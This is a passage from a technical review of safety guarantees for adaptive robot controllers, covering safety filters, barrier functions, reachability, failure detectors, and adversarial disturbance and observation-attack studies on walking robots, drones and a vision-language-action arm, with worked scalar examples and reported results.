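Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice, putting the holes in different places in the old and new tasks. They trained ten policies per method. After unrestricted training on the new lake, only one of the ten policies still avoided the holes on the old lake. Six did with a conventional penalty on changing important weights, and all ten did with SafeAdapt. Every method solved the new lake. On larger lakes, SafeAdapt remained perfectly safe on the old task but did slightly worse on the new one.

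The certificate covers only the old task, so it does not limit how many times the agent falls into holes while exploring the new lake. The proof also requires a finite list of states and actions, a label for every action that could lead directly to an unsafe state, and at least one safe action in every state. A car too close to a wall to stop violates the last condition.

These requirements would be much harder to meet for a policy that adapts in context. Its weights stay fixed, so limiting them would not restrict how it adapts, and the certificate would have to cover every possible history instead. The number of histories grows exponentially with their length, which was also the obstacle with the cart-pole's augmented state.

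In the work described here, SCARED, SafeMeta, SafeAdapt, and Ni and Kamgarpour's method were tested only in simulation. *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* (2025) also evaluates its method only in simulation, on Frozen Lake and three control tasks. Early mistakes that a real robot may not survive did not end these experiments, because a simulated agent that exceeds its budget simply starts another episode.

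## What can a runtime monitor guarantee when the policy keeps changing?

SCARED gives a policy its remaining cost budget as an input but doesn't stop the policy from exceeding it. A *safety filter* sits between the policy and the motors, checks every proposed action, and replaces any that could lead to harm. The check doesn't depend on how the policy chose the action, so the same filter can work with a fixed policy or one that changes with its context.

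*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of such a filter. A *fallback policy* can keep the plant inside a safe set, a *monitor* checks whether the fallback could still do so after a proposed action, and an *intervention scheme* chooses what to apply if it couldn't.

The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the plant is in the safe set now. If the proposed action passes the check, every next state allowed by the known limits on the plant is also in the safe set. If the action fails, the filter replaces it with one that passes, and the fallback ensures that such an action exists. Either way, the plant is in the safe set at the next step, where the same argument applies.

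The filter's guarantee does not depend on the policy's memory, h. The filter makes the set of all augmented states (x, h) with a safe x and *any* h invariant, so nobody has to work out which memories are possible. But the guarantee does depend on correct limits on the plant. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, call the conditions under which a filter's guarantee holds its *operational design domain*.

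### A filter for the plant with one unknown number

Take the plant x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t) again. Suppose a is between 1.0 and 1.4, the disturbance w is at most 0.05 in size, the motor limits u to between −1 and 1, and x must stay between −1 and 1. The fallback u = −x keeps x within its limits, because it makes the next state (a − 1)·x + w, which is at most 0.45 in size.

At x = 0.5, a·x + w is between 0.45 and 0.75, so every action from −1 to 0.25 keeps the next state within the limits. If the policy proposes 0.6, the filter applies 0.25. At x = 1, a·x + w is between 0.95 and 1.45, and the allowed actions are −1 to −0.45. The filter works equally well for any source of proposals, including a random number generator.

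Now suppose a heavy load has raised a to 1.6. At x = 1 the filter still permits an action of −0.45, which takes the plant to 1.15 even without a disturbance. The plant can still recover, since the strongest action, −1, would bring it to 0.84.

A filter that interferes less leaves less room for such errors. Suppose the limits are walls at −3 and 3. The edge of the filter's safe set must lie inside the walls, because from x = 3 the plant can reach 3.25 even when the motor pushes back with full force. The largest set in which the motor can always keep the plant ends where 1.4·x − 1 + 0.05 = x, or x = 2.375. If a is really 1.6, the motor can't stop a plant at that edge from crossing the wall. Even with full force and the most helpful disturbances, the plant moves to 2.75 and then to 3.35.

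### What each kind of filter checks

The *Simplex architecture* pairs an unverified, high-performance controller with a simple, verified one, and a decision module chooses between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the *recoverable* states as a set within the safety limits that the plant never leaves under the simple controller. The decision module must switch to the simple controller before the plant can leave this set. A common rule shrinks the set by the farthest the state could move in one time step, and switches when the state leaves the smaller set. In the example with limits of ±1, a proposal of 0.6 at x = 0.5 could take x to 1.35, so Simplex would replace the proposal with the fallback action, −0.5, instead of trimming it to 0.25.

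The backup controller only has to keep the robot safe, not do its job. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller is a predefined maneuver that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup controller. In one of its case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoid collisions, although the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands.

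*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes how the decision module can base its choice on *real-time reachability*, which computes, in the time available, where the plant could go. But *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex is safe only if the safety controller and decision module run correctly in every control cycle. A large network on the same computer could void the guarantee just by slowing them down.

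A *control barrier function*, h, is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter limits how quickly h can shrink:

h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x(t)), for every allowed plant and disturbance

where γ is between 0 and 1. Among the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter applies the one closest to the policy's proposal. In the example, let h = 1 − |x|. With γ = 1, the condition requires only that the next state be in the set, which gives the filter worked out above. With γ = 0.2, at least 80% of the margin must remain after each step. At x = 0.5 the next state can then be at most 0.6 in size, and the filter cuts the proposed 0.6 to −0.15. A small γ makes the filter intervene earlier and more gradually.

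A *reachability filter* starts by computing how safe each state is under the best possible control. If l(x) is the distance to the nearest failure, negative once the plant has failed, the value of a state is

V(x) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the smallest l(x(t)) at any future time

The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest possible safe set, which is −2.375 to 2.375 in the example with walls. The simplest filter lets the policy act until the plant reaches the edge of this set, then applies the safest action. Wang and colleagues warn that this switching can make the robot's motion erratic if the policy keeps pushing toward the edge. They recommend computing V numerically for systems with few dimensions and a known model, and using learned approximations for larger ones.

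Simulating one escape maneuver is often easier than evaluating every state. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares filters that classify a state as recoverable if a chosen backup policy can bring the plant to a known safe region within a fixed time without breaking a limit on the way. For a car, the backup policy might brake to a stop.

All these filters need an estimate of the current state. *Physical AI* lists fresh estimates with justified error bounds among their requirements, along with a fallback for when the filter's optimization fails. Delay can also turn a recoverable state into an unrecoverable one.

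### Driving on a floor the filter doesn't know about

Borquez and Fisac tested what happens outside a filter's design conditions by racing simulated model cars on tracks with sharper corners than those in training. Their filter simulates three escape maneuvers, which all brake to a stop but steer straight, fully left or fully right. They built it for a friction coefficient of 1.05, then lowered the friction to 0.6 without changing the filter. Each cell covers 60 laps:

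| Filter | Crashes at normal friction | Crashes at low friction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 60 |
| Permissive, γ = 0.55 | 0 | 10 |
| Cautious, γ = 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| γ set by the policy's confidence | 0 | 0 |

At normal friction the filter protected a very poor policy, as the theory predicts. At low friction the guarantee no longer applied, but the cautious filter's extra margin was still enough. At normal friction, laps were about one second slower with the cautious filter than with the permissive one.

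The last version in the table avoids most of that loss by becoming more cautious when the policy's input looks unfamiliar. It measures unfamiliarity with an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, because the reconstruction is poor when the input is unfamiliar. The autoencoder can't measure friction. Caution rose at the sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and those happened to be where low friction was dangerous. Ice on a track that the policy had often driven would probably not have increased caution.

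A smaller γ also isn't safer under every modeling error. Suppose a is 1.6 in the scalar example with limits of ±1, there are no disturbances, and the policy always pushes as far as the filter allows. With γ = 1, x settles at about 1.19. With γ = 0.2, x rises by 0.15 at every step, even past 1, because outside the safe set the same condition requires only that the violation shrink by 20% per step in the filter's model. By the time the filter applies full force, x is too large for that force to stop it from rising.

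### How a filter can confuse the policy it protects

A filter may keep a robot safe by preventing it from completing its task. In *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a simulated Unitree Go2 had to jump across a 25 cm gap while an adversary pushed it with up to 30 newtons. A filter that only prevented failures kept the robot safe in 85.6% of 1,000 episodes, but the robot crossed the gap in only 0.8%. The paper's own filter also keeps the crossing and a safe landing achievable, and with it the robot crossed and stayed safe in 86.9% of episodes.

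Oh and colleagues prove that their filter preserves safety for any task policy if the filter's values are exact. They state that this guarantee doesn't automatically extend to learned values. In their experiment, neural networks approximated the values, and about 13% of episodes still ended in failure.

Filtering creates another difficulty for a policy that adapts in context, because the filter's corrections become part of the policy's history. Suppose a = 1.2 in the scalar example, and the filter cuts a proposed action of 0.6 to 0.25 at x = 0.5. The plant moves to 0.85. If the policy's memory holds the proposed action instead of the applied one, the simple estimate of a is (0.85 − 0.6)/0.5 = 0.5. The policy then applies −0.425 instead of the correct −1.02. The filter still keeps the plant within the limits, but it has made the policy worse at controlling the plant.

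Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, found a related problem on a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot. They used two pretrained policies that infer the robot's dynamics from a short history of its movements. The robot had to reach toward a basketball while a barrier-function filter kept it out of a zone around the ball. With one policy, which had been trained without the filter, the robot thrashed so violently that operators had to stop it in five of ten trials.

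Mohnot and colleagues then trained that policy with the filter active and gave it information about the nearest constraint, a history of the filter's corrections, and the corrected version of its previous action. After this training, the policy completed all ten trials, and the share of time it spent violating constraints fell from 47% to 8%. Some violations remained partly because the filter could relax its constraints when it found no action that satisfied them all. The other policy, SONIC, needed no emergency stops with or without this training, so the problem depends on the policy.

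### Filters that learn about the plant

A filter that covers every a from 1.0 to 1.4 is overcautious if the actual value is 1.2. The filter can narrow this range using its own measurements. If x = 0.5, u = 0.25 and the next state is 0.85, then a·0.5 + w = 0.6. Since w is at most 0.05 in size, a must be between 1.1 and 1.3. The narrower range raises the largest allowed action at x = 0.85 from −0.24 to about −0.16.

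This method is called *set-membership identification*, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Recursive Estimation in Adaptive Safety-Critical Control* (2023) develops it for use with barrier functions. The guarantee holds as long as a is constant and the disturbance limit is correct. But if a later rises to 1.4, the narrowed filter permits an input of −0.35 at x = 1, which takes the plant to at least 1.05 unless a disturbance pushes it back. The original filter would have kept the plant within the limits.

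*Adaptive control barrier functions* apply the cancellation from the classical stability proof to safety. Take the continuous plant ẋ = a·x + u with a wall at x = 1, and let h = 1 − x. If â is the estimate of a, the filter can require

u ≤ −â·x

which would keep x from rising if the estimate were correct. With an error ã = a − â, the margin h can still shrink, at a rate of up to ã·x. Now subtract a penalty for the error from the margin:

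H = h − ã²/(2k)

where k sets the speed of adaptation. If the estimate follows dâ/dt = k·x, the two terms that contain ã cancel and H never falls. The plant therefore never hits the wall if it starts with h at least as large as ã²/(2k). For an initial error of at most 0.2 and k = 1, it has to start at x = 0.98 or below.

This works even if the estimate â doesn't converge. It rises whenever x is positive, whatever the true value of a, so it acts more like a growing safety margin than an estimate. The original method in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) is similarly restrictive because it doesn't let the state approach the edge of the safe set.

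Later methods are less strict. *High Order Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2022) uses a bound on the estimation error that engineers can check. In *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions*, Lopez and Slotine (2022) use the estimate to choose from a family of barrier functions that covers all possible models. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) proves safety without persistent excitation, even if the measured rates of change contain bounded errors. It tests the method in simulations of cruise control, a wheeled robot and a drone flying through a narrow gate. Its proof, like those for most classical adaptive controllers, requires the unknown parameters to appear linearly in the plant's equations.

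### Filters on walking robots

In *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) built a filter for four-legged robots that adapts to new obstacles and slippery floors. It models the robot as a simple vehicle with a position and a heading. It treats everything this model omits, including slipping and delays in the leg controller, as a disturbance of limited size, and accounts for the worst disturbance within that limit.

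Lin and colleagues computed reachability values for 1,000 random simulated environments and trained a network to predict them from a laser scan of the surroundings, the robot's position and heading, and the disturbance limit. On validation data, the network overestimated the value by more than 0.49 meters in at most 1% of cases, so the safety filter intervenes when the predicted value falls to 0.49 meters.

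The robot estimates the disturbance limit from its recent history. It compares its movement over the last two seconds with the movement that the model predicts:

disturbance = (actual position − predicted position) / 2 seconds

The filter collects disturbance estimates for two seconds, discards the most extreme 20%, and sets the disturbance limit to the average of the rest plus two standard deviations. In 100 simulated runs with one planner and walking policy, the robot reached its goal every time with the full filter, but 78% of the time when Lin and colleagues switched off disturbance estimation.

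They also tested five combinations of planner and walking policy on a real Unitree Go1. The robot had to get through an obstacle course, and in half of the runs an oily tarpaulin lay in front of the first obstacle. Each row combines 50 runs:

| Condition | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal floor, no filter | 19 | 31 | 0 |
| Normal floor, filter | 47 | 1 | 2 |
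| Slippery floor, no filter | 2 | 48 | 0 |
| Slippery floor, filter | 40 | 9 | 1 |

This is strong evidence that one filter can help very different policies, including planners that ignore obstacles. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated limit lags behind changes in the floor, which is consistent with the remaining collisions. With their settings, if a robot walks from a perfect floor onto one that causes a constant disturbance, the estimated limit covers only about 36% of the disturbance after one second and 96% after two. At the filter's top commanded speed of 2 meters per second, the robot travels two meters in the first second.

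The filter in *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a far more detailed model, a full physics simulation of a Unitree Go2's next five footsteps. If the simulation predicts a collision, the filter searches for safer places to put the feet. It plans about three times a second, while the walking policy keeps running at 50 times a second.

In simulation, every version tested reduced contact with obstacles, but contact still occurred in around 30 time steps per episode. More computation often increased contact. With one search method, going from three search rounds to six raised the number of time steps with contact from 29 to 46, because the robot had already moved by the time the plan was ready.

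On the real Go2, the filter moved footsteps into gaps between objects on the floor and steered the robot around a box and some poles. Planning eight footsteps ahead took about 400 milliseconds per cycle and planning six took about 200, and the robot remained stable in both cases. Shirwatkar and colleagues report that all hardware runs succeeded, but their hardware results don't include the number of runs, so readers can't use them to calculate a bound on the failure rate. The filter requires the shape and position of every obstacle in advance, and it has no formal guarantee. It penalizes predicted collisions but has no verified fallback if the search fails.

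### A learned shield for in-context reinforcement learning

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* adds a filter to SCARED. An encoder network turns the current state and history into a list of numbers. From this list, four further networks predict how much cost each possible action will lead to by the end of the episode, and the shield uses the highest prediction, Q. The margin of an action A is

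b(A) = B − Q(A)

where B is the remaining budget. The shield doesn't block actions with a negative margin. It multiplies their probability by e^b, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the remaining budget is 2 and the policy is equally likely to choose either of two actions, with predicted costs of 1 and 4. The shield lowers the probability of the expensive action from 50% to 12%.

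The paper proves a bound on how much margin can disappear in one step:

next margin ≥ b(A) − Δ − L·ε

The next margin is the margin of the action with the lowest predicted cost at the next step. Δ is the amount by which the predicted cost of A falls short of the cost actually incurred plus the predicted cost from the next state onward. ε is an upper bound on the error in predicting the next encoded state, and L is the most the predicted cost can change per unit of that error. If an action has a margin of 1, Δ is 0.3 and L·ε is 0.2, then some action at the next step has a margin of at least 0.5.

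If these errors total 0.1 per step, they can add 3 units of cost over a 30-step episode, even if the shield always picks the lowest-cost action. In tests of a closely related condition, the predictions were high enough in only 70% to 90% of steps. The paper therefore calls the margin "a soft risk signal rather than a hard certificate".

The shield ran on the same five simulated benchmarks as SCARED, with 100 test tasks each:

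| Benchmark | Average reward, SCARED → with shield | Average cost, SCARED → with shield |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 0.62 → 0.90 | 1.66 → 0.87 |
| SafeDarkMujoco, simple robot | Higher in early episodes | 4.00 → 2.99, from the third episode |
| SafeDarkMujoco, car | Higher in early episodes | 2.95 → 2.37, from the second episode |
| HalfCheetah | 253 → 154 | 1.84 → 0.35 |
| Ant | 248 → 324 | 1.34 → 0.34 |

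The shield improved both reward and cost in SafeDarkRoom and with Ant. With HalfCheetah, it lowered the cost by 81% but also lowered the reward by 39%. In the two SafeDarkMujoco tasks, the shield raised the cost in the earliest episodes, when the context held the least information. A safety filter would ideally help most at that stage, but this one learns about the hazards from the same short history as the policy. Its formal objective is also weaker than SCARED's, because it limits the average cost over all episodes instead of the cost of each one.

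### Detecting a failure without preventing it

A *failure detector* raises an alarm when it detects signs that a policy is failing, but it doesn't check whether an action is safe. An alarm helps only if it comes while the robot can still do something safe.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) connects a runtime monitor to a fallback controller. When the monitor detects that the robot's estimate of its own state has become unreliable, a fallback that uses only the remaining reliable measurements takes over. Until then, the controller restricts the robot's normal operation so that the fallback is always possible. A drone's fallback could end with it on the ground with its motors off, since it can stay there without any position measurements.

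The scalar plant has no such resting state. If its only sensor fails at x = 0 and the controller applies u = 0, disturbances of 0.05 can push x past 1 in seven steps when a = 1.4. Even an accurate alarm would come too late to prevent this if it took seven steps.

Engineers can limit false alarms with the conformal method described earlier, by setting the alarm threshold at the detector's highest score in 200 successful runs. The method does not guarantee anything about how many failures the detector misses, because the threshold comes only from successes.

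Even a good detector can give mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in 2% of its runs, and a detector catches 90% of failures but also raises an alarm in 5% of successful runs. In 1,000 runs it gives 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so operators may start to ignore it.

Reducing false alarms usually adds delay. A detector that runs ten times a second and is wrong in 1% of its checks would stop a healthy robot about every ten seconds. If the robot stops only after three alarms in a row, the rate falls to about one in a million checks, if the errors are independent. Errors in consecutive readings often have the same cause, so the real improvement would be smaller. Waiting for three alarms also adds 0.2 seconds of delay, during which a robot moving at 2 meters per second travels another 40 centimeters.

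### When policy and filter read the same history

Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous action once in 100 hours, and its filter misses one dangerous action in 100. If the two errors are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in 10,000 hours. If both errors come from the same faulty measurement, one can get through as often as once in 100 hours, the same rate as with no filter.

Many designs make it likely that the policy and its safeguard will fail from the same cause. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes how both controllers in the Simplex architecture receive the same sensor data. If the sensor in the scalar example reads 0.5 when x is really 1, the filter permits an action of 0.25, and with a = 1.2, x becomes 1.45.

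A filter that learns needs a correct history as well as the correct measurement of the current state that a fixed filter needs. Suppose a = 1.4 and the motor applies 0.25 at x = 0.5, which moves the plant to 0.95, but the action is recorded as 0.4. A filter that narrows its range from this record calculates that a is between 1.0 and 1.2, and at x = 0.95 it permits actions up to −0.19. An action of −0.19 takes the plant to 1.14, outside the safe set. The fixed filter would have required −0.38 or less and kept the plant within the limits. A policy that infers a from the same record will also underestimate how fast the plant can diverge, so it is more likely to propose an unsafe action.

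The latent Q-barrier shield has this weakness by design, because the policy and the shield share one encoder. All four cost networks also use the encoder's output, so their agreement is weak evidence that a prediction is right. A collision missing from the record would also cause the shield to overestimate the remaining budget. In Lin and colleagues' system, the main planner and the filter's disturbance estimator both rely on a position estimate from the same laser scanner. If the robot slides across the floor and the position estimate doesn't reflect it, the disturbance estimator won't detect the slide either.

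In the scalar example, the first correct record after the false one puts a between 1.35 and 1.45, which contradicts the earlier range of 1.0 to 1.2. The filter could treat this contradiction as an alarm and return to its original range, but by then the plant has left the safe set.

A designer can avoid this by letting the history widen the filter's range but never narrow it below the original. The filter then gains no performance from the history, but a false history can only make it more cautious than the fixed filter.

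## Can small disturbances over time defeat a controller that passed its tests?

Random testing can miss a rare sequence of disturbances that always causes a failure, even if each disturbance is no larger than those in the test. The order matters because each disturbance moves the plant, and may change the controller's memory, before the next one arrives.

The controller that estimates a from its last step shows this on the plant x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t) with a = 1.2. Suppose it starts at x = 0.02 with a correct estimate, and three disturbances of size 0.05 arrive, one positive and two negative:

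| Order of disturbances | Next three states |
|---|---|
| +, −, − | 0.05, −0.175, −0.225 |
| −, −, + | −0.05, −0.175, 0.225 |
| −, +, − | −0.05, −0.075, −0.125 |

With the same three disturbances, x peaks at 0.225 in two of the orders and at 0.125 in the third. A controller given the value of a would keep x at or below 0.05 in every order.

A controller that runs 50 times a second receives 100 disturbances in two seconds. Even if each disturbance had only two possible values, there would be about 10³⁰ possible sequences. Random tests cover almost none of them, so researchers train a second network, called an *adversary*, to search for the harmful ones.

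### Learned disturbances on walking robots

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained adversaries against two walking policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The simpler policy has no recurrent memory and acts on its command, its latest sensor readings and its own previous action. In simulation, the robot walked on flat ground while forces of up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis pushed its body. Standard tests used constant pushes, pushes that changed every two seconds, and brief impacts, and none of them made the robot fall in 1,000 trials. The adversary with the same force limits made it fall every time.

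A thousand trials without a fall put the failure probability below 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for pushes drawn the same way.

People found the weakness hard to exploit. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with robotics backgrounds five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with a joystick, which controlled the pushes and part of the walking command. Three succeeded, and their robots stayed up for 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary that could change its output only five times a second needed 1.4 seconds to topple it. This policy would probably have passed manual testing by experts too.

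The other policy was much more robust. It has a recurrent memory, and a team had used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots that explore underground spaces. Here the adversary could alter the walking commands and add errors to the robot's estimate of its orientation. With errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance on flat ground in simulation and on the real machine. In the real test, an emergency stop ended the run before the robot hit the floor. When Shi and colleagues scaled the errors down to 2°, the robot kept walking in both settings.

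Errors of this size do occur. Motion capture showed that the robot's own orientation estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3° on a flat indoor floor. But natural errors don't follow a sequence chosen to topple the robot, and this test also used adversarial commands. The 2° result doesn't establish a safe limit either, because it came from scaling down an existing attack instead of searching for the most effective attack at that size.

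Within the limits that Shi and colleagues set, altered commands, orientation errors and small forces on the feet each failed to topple the robot alone, but any two together succeeded. On simulated stairs, the adversary's early disturbances turned the robot toward the edge of a step, where later ones made it fall.

Shi and colleagues then continued the policy's training in simulation, using the adversary instead of random disturbances 5% of the time. After this retraining, a new adversary couldn't topple the simulated or the real robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The robot also followed its speed commands about as well as before, with average errors changing by less than 0.01 meters per second on four kinds of terrain.

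This is a clear improvement, but harmful sequences may still exist even if a search doesn't find them. In an earlier experiment, the researchers let an adversary push the simpler policy toward only one side, and retrained the policy against it. A new adversary that could push both ways then toppled the robot, mostly by pushing toward the other side. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to find every weakness. They also toppled a simulated Unitree A1 with a conventional controller, which uses a model of the robot to plan movements, so the problem isn't limited to neural networks.

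Later work has mostly used adversaries to improve training. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (2025), Zhang, Cao and colleagues argue that a policy trained under constant attack becomes too cautious. Their adversary is therefore penalized for each intervention and learns to disturb the robot only at a few critical moments. They report that a real Unitree G1 humanoid moved more robustly after this training. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) found that a two-legged robot could withstand a wider range of constant pushes after adversarial training, especially in the forward direction. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how learned disturbances affect the speed and fall rate of two simulated four-legged robots.

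### Breaking a safety limit without failing the task

A controller can exceed its safety limits while appearing to work normally, which is harder to see than a fall. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, using controllers trained to respect a cost budget. Their attacker can add small errors to what the controller observes. It has only 20 recordings of safe operation and a simulator of the task, and it can't inspect the controller or try out inputs on it.

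In a driving simulator where the cost counts steps above a speed limit, the largest errors raised the average cost per episode from 0.01 to 11.93 but lowered the average reward only from 256.5 to 246.7. In a task where a drone flies down a corridor, going from the smallest error size to the largest raised the cost from 8.7 to 256 over at most 300 steps. The reward under attack also rose, from 829 to 964, so an operator who watched only the reward would have concluded that the larger errors did less harm.

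Total cost can also mislead, because episodes that end early have less time to accumulate it. In a task where a drone flies in a circle, larger errors raised the cost per step from 0.09 to 0.26, but they also raised the share of episodes that ended early from 4% to 94%. A safety test therefore needs to report the rate of violations and early endings along with total cost.

The chosen errors did more harm than random errors of the same size in 12 of 15 simulated conditions. In the other three, random errors did at least as much harm, so an attacker with an imperfect model of the controller doesn't always find a harmful sequence of errors. On a small wheeled robot, Fan and colleagues altered the processed camera image and motion readings that reached the controller. The robot left its indoor track in 17 of 19 runs, compared with none of five runs with random errors of the same size and none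 of 20 runs without errors.

They also tested controllers that other researchers had trained to resist such errors:

| Training method | Car driving in a circle | Drone flying in a circle | Drone in a corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Random observation errors | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Attacks that maximize cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Penalty on sensitivity, basic version | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
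| Penalty on sensitivity, best version | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

The numbers are average costs per episode under attack, with one trained controller for each combination. Training with random errors or attacks helped the car somewhat but made the drone in the corridor less safe. The penalty, which discourages a policy from changing its action when its observation changes slightly, lowered the cost in every task but also made the controllers less useful. Without any attack, defended controllers earned a reward of 553 in the corridor, compared with 1,137 for the undefended one.

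Even the best defense was weaker than it first appeared. When the attacker could also use the controller's own network, the car's cost rose from 0.8 to 7.5. Fan and colleagues also tried adding noise to the published recordings, but this sometimes made the attack more effective. A wider safety margin worked better in one task, where controllers that drove more slowly had no violations when errors were small or medium.

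Limiting how strongly a controller reacts to each observation isn't enough if the controller has memory, because small errors can accumulate. Suppose its memory moves 1% of the way toward each new reading. A constant error of 3° shifts the memory by only 0.03° in the first step, but by 1.9° after 100 steps, which take two seconds at 50 steps per second. Checks on incoming data can have the same weakness. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that small sensor drifts in a simulated humanoid could pass each check and still accumulate, and that defenses recovered the task in only some cases.

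### What remains after the disturbance ends

Even a controller with no memory may be unable to recover once a disturbance has stopped. Suppose a = 1.4 in the scalar plant and the motor can apply at most 1 in either direction. Full force brings the plant from x = 2.4 to 2.36, and it recovers, but from x = 2.6 the plant moves to 2.64 even at full force and never recovers. If small disturbances move the plant from 2.4 to 2.6, it can't recover even after they stop.

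*Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of lasting effect on OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that controls a simulated robot arm. The researchers added a small patch with a pattern designed to disrupt the arm's actions to the model's camera images. On LIBERO-Long, a set of long tasks, its success rate fell from 91% to 9% when the patch stayed in view throughout.

To find out how much of the damage lasted, Wu and colleagues saved the simulation at several points, removed the patch, and let the same model continue with the same number of steps left. The model plans its movements in 0.4-second *chunks* of eight actions. The researchers counted chunks from when the patch began to change the model's actions more than a random pattern would.

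A low success rate after the adversarial patch is removed could have several ordinary causes, so three controls tested for them from the same starting points. The first covered the same part of the image with a patch of random content, to test whether the blocked view explained the result. The second used no patch but added random errors to the actions, each as large as the error the adversarial patch had caused at the same point in the run, to test whether the size of the errors alone could explain it. Random errors in changing directions partly cancel out, so the third used the same error sizes but kept one random direction for the whole episode.

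After five chunks, or two seconds, the share of episodes that the robot could still complete was:

| Disturbance before removal | LIBERO-Long | LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random patch | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| Random errors of matched size | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Matched errors in a fixed direction | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| Adversarial patch | 36.2% | 39.3% |

LIBERO-Goal is another set of ten tasks. The results cover 69 and 89 episodes respectively, and the differences are far too large to be chance. The adversarial patch evidently pushed the arm in directions that were particularly bad for the task, although Wu and colleagues don't identify why those directions were so bad. OpenVLA, an older version of the model, showed a similar effect in 33 episodes, recovering in 3% of them after the adversarial patch and in 42% after the random one.

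"Unrecoverable" here means that the robot reached its step limit. Every failed run ended this way, and no object left the workspace. The test therefore shows lost progress more than physical damage, although the arm touched its surroundings more often after the adversarial patch on LIBERO-Long.

Wu and colleagues also trained a *recovery adapter*, a small set of extra weights meant to make the model act as if the patch weren't there. They tested it with new patches that stayed in view, using only episodes that the original model could have completed if the patch had disappeared. On LIBERO-Long, success rose from 7.7% to 47.4% when the adapter took over after one chunk, but only to 20.5% when it took over after five. On LIBERO-Goal, success rose from 21.4% to 88.1% after one chunk and to 39.3% after five.

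Timing mattered more than the training method. A simpler method that pasted patches into ordinary demonstrations did as well as training the adapter on situations the robot reached under attack, with 48.7% on LIBERO-Long after one chunk. The researchers also chose when to activate the adapter, whereas a real robot would first have to detect the attack, which would use up some of the available time.

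### Physical state or memory?

The VLA result shows that a disturbance can have a lasting effect through the physical state. Wu and colleagues' saved checkpoints contained no memory from the model, yet replaying from them reproduced the original actions exactly. The lasting effect must therefore have come from the positions and motions of the arm and objects, along with a command stored in the gripper's low-level controller.

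Shi and colleagues' recurrent policy could also have carried the effect of earlier disturbances in its memory. Their experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the adversary kept acting until the robot lost its balance, so the robot's body and the policy's hidden state changed together. Two controllers without recurrent memory also fell, so this kind of failure doesn't require it.

An experiment could isolate the effect of the controller's memory by starting the robot twice from the same physical state, once with the disturbance in its remembered history and once without. If neither run were disturbed further, any difference between them would come from the memory.

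The scalar plant gives a small version of this experiment. Let the controller store its latest estimate of a as its memory. With a = 1.2, x = 0.5 and no action, the next state is 0.6 and the estimate is 1.2. If a disturbance of 0.1 arrives, the state is 0.7 and the estimate is 1.4. Swapping the memories gives four combinations, which lead to these next states:

| | Memory without the disturbance (1.2) | Memory with the disturbance (1.4) |
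|---|---|---|
| State without the disturbance (0.6) | 0 | −0.12 |
| State with the disturbance (0.7) | 0 | −0.14 |

The controller brings the plant to zero from either state when its estimate is correct, so the disturbance has a lasting effect here only through the memory. This is the opposite of the VLA result.

On a real robot, the two physical states would have to match in every detail that affects what happens next. Wu and colleagues found that their simulator's standard snapshots omitted the gripper's stored command, which was enough to change the first action after a restart. The experiment would also need a control in which both histories are undisturbed, because two undisturbed histories can lead to different actions. Each memory should be one that could plausibly accompany that physical state, because otherwise the test would measure how the controller reacts to an impossible situation.

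The remedy depends on where the harm is. If it is in the physical state, the robot needs a recovery maneuver, and clearing its memory won't help. If it is in the memory, clearing the memory may be enough, but this also removes what the robot has correctly learned about its load or the floor. Zhao and colleagues' memory-wiping tests showed how much this can reduce performance.

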